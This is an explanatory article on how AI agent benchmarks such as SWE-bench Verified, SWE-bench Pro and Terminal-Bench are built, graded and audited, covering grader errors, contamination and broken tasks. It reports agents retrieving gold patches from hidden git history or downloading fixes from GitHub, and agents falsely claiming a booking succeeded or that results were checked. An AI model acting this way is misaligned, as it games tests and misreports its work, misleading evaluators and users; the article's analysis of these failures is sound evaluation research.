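# Agent benchmarks for web search, tool use and coding: what they measure and whether scores transfer to real use

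## What an agent benchmark is and what its score can show

An agent benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing AI agents, together with an environment for carrying them out and a procedure for grading the results. An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a browser, a command line or an application's interface. The main result is usually a single score, the share of tasks the agent passed. AI companies quote these scores when they release a model, and buyers rely on them when they choose one.

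Older benchmarks for language models mostly posed questions with fixed answers. Agents are harder to test because an agent may take hundreds of steps, change files or records, and produce a result that nobody foresaw. NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes, left agents out of its guide to automated testing, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), because agents raise extra questions about consistency, the software around the model and how to isolate the test.

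### One task from instruction to score

An invented task might read, "Book Ms Ortiz on the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Chicago on Friday, and charge the card on file." For this task, the benchmark's designers have built a simple simulated airline with a database of flights, customers and bookings. This is the environment, which is everything the agent can observe and change during the task. The agent interacts with it through tools, which are functions for searching flights, reading a customer's record and creating a booking.

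The model chooses each step, but it cannot run anything by itself. Software called the scaffold gives the model the instruction and the list of tools, executes each tool call the model writes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Many people call the scaffold a harness, which is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness, the software that sets up the tasks and collects the grades.

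Suppose the model searches, finds three direct flights, picks the cheapest and calls the booking function. The function returns an error because the card has expired. The model overlooks the error and tells the customer that the flight is booked. The trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, includes all of this. The grader, the procedure that turns the result into a score, could check the agent's closing message or the booking database. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses nearly the same case to argue that the outcome is the reservation in the database, and that the closing message is no evidence of it. Here the database holds no reservation, so the agent fails the task.

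A benchmark repeats this over a few hundred tasks, and the score, written pass@1, is the share passed in a single attempt. The score depends on both the model and the scaffold. A different scaffold might have stopped at the error message and shown it to the model again, and the same model would have passed.

### Five kinds of grader

Coding benchmarks usually grade an agent's work by running software tests on it. SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, hides these tests from the agent. Tests cover only what their writers thought of, so when they are wrong, it is typically because they pass incorrect code. For example, KernelBench grades programs for graphics chips by running them on random inputs, but the inputs varied only in value, never in shape or memory layout. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that this overstated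 the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

When the result is a fact or a figure, the grader can compare it with a stored answer. This method tends to fail by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the stored answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on this benchmark, then 95% after researchers repaired the grading and some ambiguous tasks and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from fixing the grader. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, put the effect of the overly strict matching at 17%, which leaves a good deal of the increase to the scaffold and the other repairs. If matching is loosened so that the grader only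 looks for the right string somewhere in the reply, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer.

A final-state check, like the one in the airline example, compares the environment at the end with the state it should be in. The agent's claims about what it did do not affect the result, but the check's accuracy depends on how well the designer has specified the right end state. If it checks only for the new booking, it passes an agent that also cancelled Ms Ortiz's return flight. If the right response was to refuse and change nothing, it passes an agent that never did anything, a flaw that Zhu and colleagues found in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The right end state can also change over time. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser broke when live websites changed their layout or addresses, which lowered one agent's score on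 that part of the test by 28 points.

A second language model often acts as judge of reports, conversations and other open-ended work, normally using a written list of criteria. Its typical error is to pass wrong work that looks right. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that screened a transaction agent in live use recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. A judge can also give different verdicts on the same work when it grades it again.

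Human review is the standard for checking the other four. It is slow and expensive, and it is inconsistent because reviewers tire and experts disagree about what a good report should contain. Reviewers are also open to suggestion. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, displayed the model judge's verdict on the form where people recorded their own labels, and acknowledges that this pulls their labels towards the verdict. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of how far reviewers or judges agreed.

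### Terms for what can go wrong

Zhu and colleagues' audit popularised two terms that separate faults in the task from faults in the grading. A task has *task validity* when agents can solve it if and only if they have the ability it is meant to test. KernelBench lacked task validity when correct answers stayed in the chip's memory, where an agent could read them without writing a working program. A lack of task validity can also make a capable agent fail. Anthropic describes tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place.

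*Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a result if and only if the agent did the task. CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, fell short because it counted one kind of database attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the log, even if the database had never executed the command.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a score or ranking would stay the same if someone repeated the evaluation with other tasks, runs or scaffolds. In one experiment that Caban cites, success rates on a customer-service benchmark varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A reliable score can still be wrong. For example, two judges who read the same distorted conversation may agree perfectly about it, but Caban argues that their agreement is not evidence that the score is valid.

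*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the benchmark, such as in real use. An airline agent may do well with cooperative simulated customers but grant a real customer a refund that the rules forbid because the customer keeps asking.

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers, such as the published fix for a bug the model is asked to repair. An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test, which is called search-time contamination. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which browsing agents visited the site hosting the benchmark's dataset.

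A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so alike that it can no longer distinguish them. Saturation can hide real progress. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review company, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 until the company replaced its short coding tests with longer tasks, where the improvement showed.

### How grader errors combine

Graders make two kinds of mistake, and they push the score in opposite directions. Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of correct work that the grader rejects and *b* the share of wrong work that it accepts. Then

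observed pass rate = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks correctly, and the grader rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 20% of wrong work. The measured success rate is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.69, only one percentage point below the true rate. But over 1,000 tasks, the grader would fail 70 correct results and pass 60 wrong ones, for a total of 130 errors. More than a fifth of the recorded failures would be tasks the agent had completed correctly.

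The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled and shifted the measured rate by only 0.04. Such errors may be tolerable when measuring an overall rate, but not when finding out which tasks an agent can do or training the next model on the verdicts.

The two errors nearly cancel at 70% only because of the particular error rates in this example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also gives the true success rate at which they balance exactly, which is *b*/(*a* + *b*) in the notation above, or two thirds here. The benchmark overstates success rates below that point and understates those above it, so a true 30% is measured as 41% and a true 95% as 86.5%. An agent that never succeeds still scores 20%, and one that always succeeds scores only 90%.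 The errors also multiply gaps between systems by 1 − *a* − *b*, so a true lead of 10 points is measured as 7.

If the error rates are the same for every system, and *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, the ranking stays the same. But the error rates can differ between systems. A second agent with a true rate of 65% would score 72.5%, and rank above the better agent, if its wrong answers were more persuasive and the grader accepted 40% of them.

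Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for *p*: *p* = (observed rate − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). Estimating those rates requires a large enough sample that people have also graded. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, and about 200 human-graded cases narrow the uncertainty in the corrected score to a range of 10 points. In the recommendation study, one catalogue had only three human labels for one of the two classes, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero, which is impossible.

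### Three claims that people rest on a score

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that philosophers of measurement disagree about whether validity is a property of a test or of a conclusion drawn from it. The second view is more useful for agent benchmarks, because people draw at least three different conclusions from the same score, and evidence that is sufficient for one may be nearly irrelevant to another.

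The most modest claim is that this system did these tasks. To support it, evaluators need to check the grader against human judgement on a sample and look at the trajectories, since an agent can reach the right result by copying a later version of the code from the project's history. They also need to describe the system fully, including its limits on steps and cost, and run it more than once. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent may fail on the same tasks every time or on different ones each time, and that an accuracy figure doesn't show which. Some benchmarks therefore also report pass^k, the share of tasks solved in all of *k* attempts.

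To claim that one model is better than another, an evaluator has to rule out chance. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 tasks right. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 may be higher only by chance. Comparing the two models task by task is a more sensitive test than checking whether their intervals overlap. Even so, if the rival solved every task the first model did and four more, a simple sign test would give a one in eight chance of a split that lopsided between equally good models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, also distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions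 but not on the wider population, which is usually what people care about. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The scaffold also makes it harder to compare models. Running both models in the same generic scaffold can be unfair, because a model trained to work with its developer's own tools does worse there. Giving each model its best scaffold avoids this problem but compares whole products rather than models. Either design is defensible as long as the evaluator states which one it is. The grading should be identical in both cases, as NAAIMES insists.

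The claim that matters most to buyers is that a system will do a given job in real use. Even a carefully built benchmark cannot establish this without evidence from the job itself, either a trial on real work or a study showing that scores on the benchmark have predicted results there. A chain of separate findings is a weak substitute. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that such a chain can fail even when every study in it is sound, and arithmetic supports this. If a score correlates at 0.7 with some ability, and that ability correlates at 0.7 with success on the job, the score and success on the job may still be uncorrelated.

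Whether an agent is suitable for real use also depends on how serious its failures are and how closely people supervise it, and a pass rate measures neither. The Princeton researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be adequate when a person checks its work but inadequate when nobody does. Before letting customers use the booking agent, an airline would have to find out how often the agent charges the wrong amount, whether anyone notices in time, and how the airline's own staff compare on the same requests.

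## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: software changes graded by hidden tests

Designers of coding benchmarks rarely have to invent tasks, because open-source projects keep public records of their bugs and the changes that fixed them. In 2023, SWE-bench turned 2,294 of these records, from 12 Python projects, into tasks for agents. A smaller selection, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of coding ability in announcements of new models. OpenAI, which had organised that selection, stopped using it in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation five months later.

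### How a bug fix becomes a task

On GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, a user who finds a bug opens an issue, a written report of the problem. A developer who has a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. SWE-bench's tasks come from merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. The changes to the program became the gold patch, the human-written reference solution, and the changes to the test files supplied the tests for the task.

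The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix. It searches the code, edits files and submits its changes as a patch. The grader then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The *pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent passes the task only if every test in both sets passes.

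One of the simplest tasks, django-11099, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django checked usernames against a pattern that ended in `$`. In Python, `$` matches the end of a text but also the point just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The gold patch changes two lines of one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end. A fail-to-pass test for this bug would submit a username ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it, while pass-to-pass tests would check that ordinary usernames still work.

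Many of the original tasks were unfair to the agent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mentions tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix, ambiguous issue descriptions, and tests that failed because of the computer's setup. In 2024 OpenAI therefore asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers independently reviewing each one. This review produced the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

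### What the format leaves out

The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that they estimated under 15 minutes for 39% of the Verified tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. These estimates are probably too low. When the evaluation group METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The changes are still small, with gold patches averaging 5 changed lines in the shortest category and 14 in the next.

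About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and only 9% add a feature, because of how the designers chose them. They required a merged change with new tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. Reviewers then removed unclear issues, including some that a developer could have cleared up by asking a question. An agent in SWE-bench never has to find out what somebody wants, choose between two designs or revise its work after a reviewer objects. The tests also don't measure whether code is readable and easy to maintain, so the project's maintainers might still reject a patch that passes.

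The range of code is also narrow. Django supplies nearly half of the tasks, five projects supply more than 80%, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Within these limits, Brand and Denain thought a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by itself. That holds only if the tests are correct and the model was not trained on the answers, and OpenAI's audit cast doubt on both conditions.

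### Tests that reject correct patches

In the six months before the audit, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and a second team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required an implementation detail that wasn't in the issue. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that weren't part of the issue, and another 5.1% had other faults.

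The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too strict. Pylint checks Python code, and one part of it, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's structure. The author of the issue wanted these diagrams to show the data types that programmers declare in their code. The developer who made the change added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing a function of that name. If an agent chooses another name or solves the issue without such a function, the import fails and Python stops before running any of the tests in the file, so the agent fails the task even if its diagrams are correct.

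The tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the issue describes. Sympy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` solves *x*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *p*), that is, it finds numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. When *a* is a multiple of *p*, zero is a solution, but the function left it out. In the issue's example, *n* = 5, *a* = 17 × 17 and *p* = 17, so 0⁵ and *a* both leave a remainder of 0. An agent can fix this with a short check. However, the original pull request resolved three issues and also made the function work when *p* is not a prime number. The tests cover all three issues, but the agent sees only one. OpenAI's models often fixed the bug described to them and failed on the other two.

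OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, not far above the best result at the time. The share of flawed tasks could be higher than 16.4%, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid. Brand and Denain started from 85 tasks that none of the five best systems solved, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 of them invalid. Applying that 35% rate to all the unsolved tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two systems solved gives 10%. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the gap between the two estimates. At Epoch AI's rate, OpenAI's 138 tasks would have included about 48 invalid ones, or just under 10% of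 the benchmark. OpenAI's engineers found fault with a larger share of the tasks they checked, even though Brand and Denain had tried to be strict. When six or more people check a task, someone is more likely to notice a hidden requirement, but they still have to judge whether the task is broken or only awkward.

An audit of tasks that a model fails is also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests that strengthened the grading on 50.2% of Verified tasks. Agents' scores fell by 14.56 percentage points on average, and the agent in first place dropped to fifth. Some of the newly rejected patches may be correct, because new tests can be too strict, as old ones can. Brand and Denain warn that tests only the gold patch can pass would make a task harder or even impossible. Still, a drop this large suggests that wrong passes on Verified are at least as serious a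 problem as wrong failures.

### Evidence that models had seen the answers

All 500 tasks come from public code, and the fixes have been online for years. To test whether models remembered them, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a task's description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact wording from the problem statement for some tasks.

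Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others that the models had memorized the fixes. Gemini received only the identifier of the username task and reproduced the change from `$` to `\Z`, which it could not have inferred from the identifier. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django should make no database query when the username is missing. Its patch also covered a missing password, as the gold patch does, although the hint did not include that case. Claude quoted six lines from the astronomy library Astropy, including the programmer's comment. But the gold patch for that task deletes those lines, so they were already in Astropy's public code before the fix, and any agent working on the task could read them. Claude was evidently familiar with the project, but this is weaker evidence that it had memorized the fix.

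OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model remembered, so the exercise shows that contamination exists but not how much it affects scores. A better indication of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered Django adding this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI shows the reasoning for only this task, and GPT-5.2 may have passed some of the others by guessing a conventional name. The example still shows how flawed tests make contamination worse, because an agent that remembers the later release notes passes a task that an agent relying on the issue alone fails.

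Outside researchers cannot inspect the training data, so they look for knowledge that a model should not have. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) asked two Claude models to name the files a fix would change, without seeing any code. The models had only the text of the issue in one condition, and also a list of the project's files in the other. For comparison, the researchers used issues in five other popular Python projects from the BeetleBox dataset, and tasks from *SWE-rebench*, whose builders keep adding recent ones. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

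| Source of tasks | All files right, issue only | At least one right, issue only | All files right, with file list | At least one right, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 21% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

The gap of 65% against 12 to 17% probably exaggerates the effect. Naming every changed file is easier when a fix touches only one, and the researchers did not match the tasks for the number of files. Naming at least one correct file is a fairer comparison. Claude still does far better on Verified by that measure when it sees only the issue, but when it also has the file list, it does no better on Verified than on the January 2025 tasks.

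There is still good evidence that Claude knew the layout of these projects without looking at them. It is harder to say whether it had memorised particular fixes, because Django makes up nearly half of Verified and programmers discuss it so much online that general familiarity could explain the results. Prathifkumar and colleagues answer that such familiarity should also help with other popular projects, such as Ansible and LangChain, which were in their comparison set. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the models know those projects about as well as they know Django.

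*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment, which tested whether agents did worse when the projects were disguised. The researchers reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. Software translated the agents' edits back so that the original tests could grade them. The scores of four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Of the four changes, renaming lowered scores the most.

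To check whether disguised code is simply harder to work with, the researchers applied the same disguise to SWE-rebench tasks newer than the models. The agents needed more steps, but their success rate stayed about the same. Part of the score on Verified therefore seems to depend on recognising the project. The agents may remember the fixes or just know the code well. Knowledge of Django's code is useful to somebody who works on Django, but an agent has no such knowledge of a company's private code and will probably do worse there than its Verified score suggests.

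Chen and colleagues also revealed issues to the models piece by piece and had experts judge whether the replies contained details that were not yet in the prompt. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which it might have inferred. By a stricter measure, every model recalled parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18% of the tasks.

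*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether the ranks of the leading systems are statistically separable, but it also compares the year of each code change with the share of the top ten systems that solved the task. If systems succeed by remembering fixes, older fixes should be easier, since they have had more time to spread through training data. The study found no detectable correlation (−0.069, 95% interval −0.148 to +0.012). This counts against the idea that old fixes are much easier than recent ones, but it is weak evidence about contamination in general, and Liu and colleagues call age only a proxy. The benchmark's designers collected all the tasks by 2023, before the leading systems appeared, so a model may be equally familiar with a fix from 2015 and one from 2022.

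### How SWE-bench Pro tried to do better

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. The paper *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and two defences against contamination. First, the 731 public tasks come from 11 projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. The designers expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. Second, they bought code from 18 startups and kept the 276 tasks they made from it private. They also held back 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, to check later whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

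The licence is only a deterrent, since the public projects are still on the open web. The private tasks, which use commercial code, offer stronger protection, and models scored lower on them. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, passed 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones. The gap may exist because commercial code is harder to work with, because models had seen some of the public code, or both.

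Pro's tasks are also bigger. The designers left out trivial edits, and the average gold patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. To avoid failures like pylint-4551, they had people add a list of requirements to each problem description and, where the tests depend on particular names, an interface that states them. In one sample task, the agent has to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements include a function named `stage_from_google_books` and specify what to do if Google returns more than one match for a book.

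When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, so about two-thirds of its successes depended on information about what the tests would check. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a competing benchmark, criticises the resulting instructions as unlike real work, and points out that those for the Google Books task run to 6,008 characters. A senior engineer would normally get a few sentences. The criticism is fair, but the length follows from the grading method. Fixed hidden tests can grade a patch fairly only if the agent knows every detail they rely on, so the designers must either write those details down or accept that correct patches will fail.

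### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

When Scale AI launched SWE-bench Pro, the best model, GPT-5, passed 23.3% of the public tasks. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%. Models improved greatly in that time, but the starting figure was artificially low because runs were limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* site gives later runs with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. Under these conditions the same Claude Sonnet 4 model scored 42.7%, up from 17.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, reached nearly 44%. Measured from Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, the rise is about 37 percentage points rather than 57.

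Even under the looser limits, Scale AI has published two different scores for GPT-5 at its high-effort setting, 36.3% and 41.8%. Scores also vary with the scaffold. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reran several models for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 37.4% in a scaffold that offers only a command line and 52.1% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and 54.7%, respectively, and OpenAI had reported 57.7%.

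Some agents also found the answers inside the test environment. Git, the system that records a project's history, stores every version of the code in a hidden folder. The standard setup for SWE-bench Pro restored the visible files to their state before the fix but left the later versions in that folder, so a single command could show the gold patch. Datacurve, which was launching its own coding benchmark, reported in May 2026 that Claude models had retrieved the patch this way, according to VentureBeat. CAIS had found agents searching the history and downloading the repaired code from GitHub. It replaced the history with a single starting version and blocked GitHub's addresses, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the answers.

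It is unclear how much this raised published scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in CAIS's setup, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported, which suggests that Anthropic's figure did not depend on the loophole. Some other models' scores on the leaderboard may have depended on it.

### How 80% is possible when about 30% of the tasks are broken

The score of 80.3% also led OpenAI to re-examine the tasks, as it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the 731 public tasks, including models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as suspicious. Agents then investigated each flagged task in the project's own environment, where they could run the tests and read nearby code. This helped them distinguish a missing requirement from an ambiguity that a careful developer could resolve. A researcher made the final decision on each task and judged 200 to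 be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The other 445 tasks went through only the automated filter, so the real number could be higher.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. Some tests are too strict about details that the instructions don't give. Some instructions omit a requirement that the tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer. Other tests check too little, so incomplete work passes. Other instructions are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

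If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score more than about 70%. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes out of 731. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482 sound ones, so even a model that solved every sound task must also have passed 105 broken ones. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, which is more realistic, it passed about 153 broken ones. Under the agents' lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them.

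Some of these passes are due to tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the most common flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, and the agents for 4.1%, about 30. But even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 passes must have come from tasks with other flaws. A task that OpenAI counts as broken is unfair but not always impossible. An agent may guess the name a test expects because the surrounding code follows a pattern, or ignore a misleading instruction because the rest of the project does things differently. It may also remember the gold patch or find it in the project's history.

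Sound tasks make up 66% of the total by the engineers' count and 73% by the agents', so every percentage point above that share must come from broken tasks. Two models that score 75% and 80% could therefore be equally good at the sound tasks. Some passes on the sound tasks may also be wrong. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests on 97 of 150 Pro tasks, and scores there fell by 16.46 points on average. It found a much higher rate of weak tests than OpenAI did, perhaps because OpenAI was looking for the most serious problem in each task, whereas *SWE-ABS* set out to write harder tests, which can improve on many that look adequate.

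Scale AI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Deng and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that a correct solution might fail the original tests. In February 2026, Scale AI partly repaired the benchmark by removing some tests that it had never meant to include and some that were outdated, such as those that required the current year to be 2025, according to the news page for its *SWE-Bench Pro* code.

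### What developers report now

Some developers still publish SWE-bench Pro scores. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, includes one and says that its evaluators altered the official environment so that agents could not find the solution in the project's history. Other developers seem to have stopped. According to Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had no Pro score as of mid-September 2026.

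OpenAI has not named a replacement. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its coding index in June, because some models had copied solutions. DeepSWE has 113 tasks that its designers wrote from scratch, and Epoch AI notes that its hand-written graders check what the program does instead of how the agent wrote it. Datacurve had an obvious interest in criticising Pro, but DeepSWE's design does address Pro's main weaknesses. The Decoder reports that with the switch, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73.

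Private code avoids most of the contamination problem. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the best system succeeded in 38.8% of attempts on a benchmark that uses code licensed from companies. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so a buyer can't infer much from the result about performance on company code in general.

AI companies also increasingly quote their own unpublished benchmarks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites GPT-5.5's score of 73.1% on OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)". OpenAI disclosed neither the benchmark's contents nor other companies' scores on it. In the same announcement, OpenAI added a note to its SWE-bench Pro score saying that AI companies had seen evidence of memorisation. Ganhotra concludes that the companies know about the problem and publish the numbers anyway.

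Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would have to disclose how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated details the tests rely on, what precautions were taken against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard. OpenAI published its findings about both benchmarks but, as Ganhotra points out, not its verdict on each task, so other developers cannot recalculate their scores using only the sound tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, that correction would be easy and useful, since roughly 500 of the public tasks would remain.

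The rule is harder to apply to internal benchmarks, which are valuable partly because nobody outside the company has seen them. But a company could publish how many tasks there are, how many people reviewed each one, how often the reviewers disagreed and how many tasks were thrown out, without revealing the tasks themselves.

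## Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks and the conditions of a run

Stanford University and the Laude Institute launched Terminal-Bench in May 2025. Contributors write its tasks by hand instead of taking them from recorded bug fixes, as SWE-bench does, so the tasks can cover almost anything a person can do by typing commands into a computer. Many involve installing large programs, running long computations or fetching files from the internet. As a result, an agent's score depends partly on the machine it runs on, how much time it has and what it can access online.

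### One task from the first release

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task: a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. A container is an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate computer. The agent types commands into the container's terminal, a text-only interface, and reads the output. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the tests check the files and programs it left.

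In one early task, the container holds a Raman spectrum of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The spectrum records how the material scatters laser light and has two characteristic peaks, called G and 2D. The agent has to fit a curve to each peak and write the peak's position, width, height and offset to a file called `results.json`, according to the instruction reproduced in Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*.

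The task is difficult because the file uses wavelengths in nanometres, while scientists usually give the positions of these peaks in wavenumbers (cm⁻¹). The Terminal-Bench team describes an agent that looked for the peaks at their usual wavenumbers without converting them. The curve-fitting program ran normally but returned nonsensical values, including negative peak heights. The agent said it was checking the results, noticed nothing wrong and submitted them. It failed because `results.json` contained the wrong numbers.

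Terminal-Bench covers a much wider range of work than SWE-bench, where agents change an existing project's code. An agent may have to build the Linux kernel from source, configure a network or fix a security vulnerability, and it often has to choose and install its own tools. In later versions, agents also produce chip designs, formal proofs, musical scores and engineering drawings.

The tasks are varied, but that doesn't make them typical. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a competing benchmark, argues that such tasks often differ from developers' actual work, so a high score may not show competence at routine jobs. This seems right, since contributors write the tasks to be hard and nobody chose them to match how often each kind of work comes up.

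### Five versions in sixteen months

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, more checking |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder tasks in seven fields |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, others repaired, new time and memory limits |

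The newest version, 4.1, keeps the 66 tasks of 4.0 and updates the graders, but the latest scores are for 4.0. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The gap between first and third place is about two tasks.

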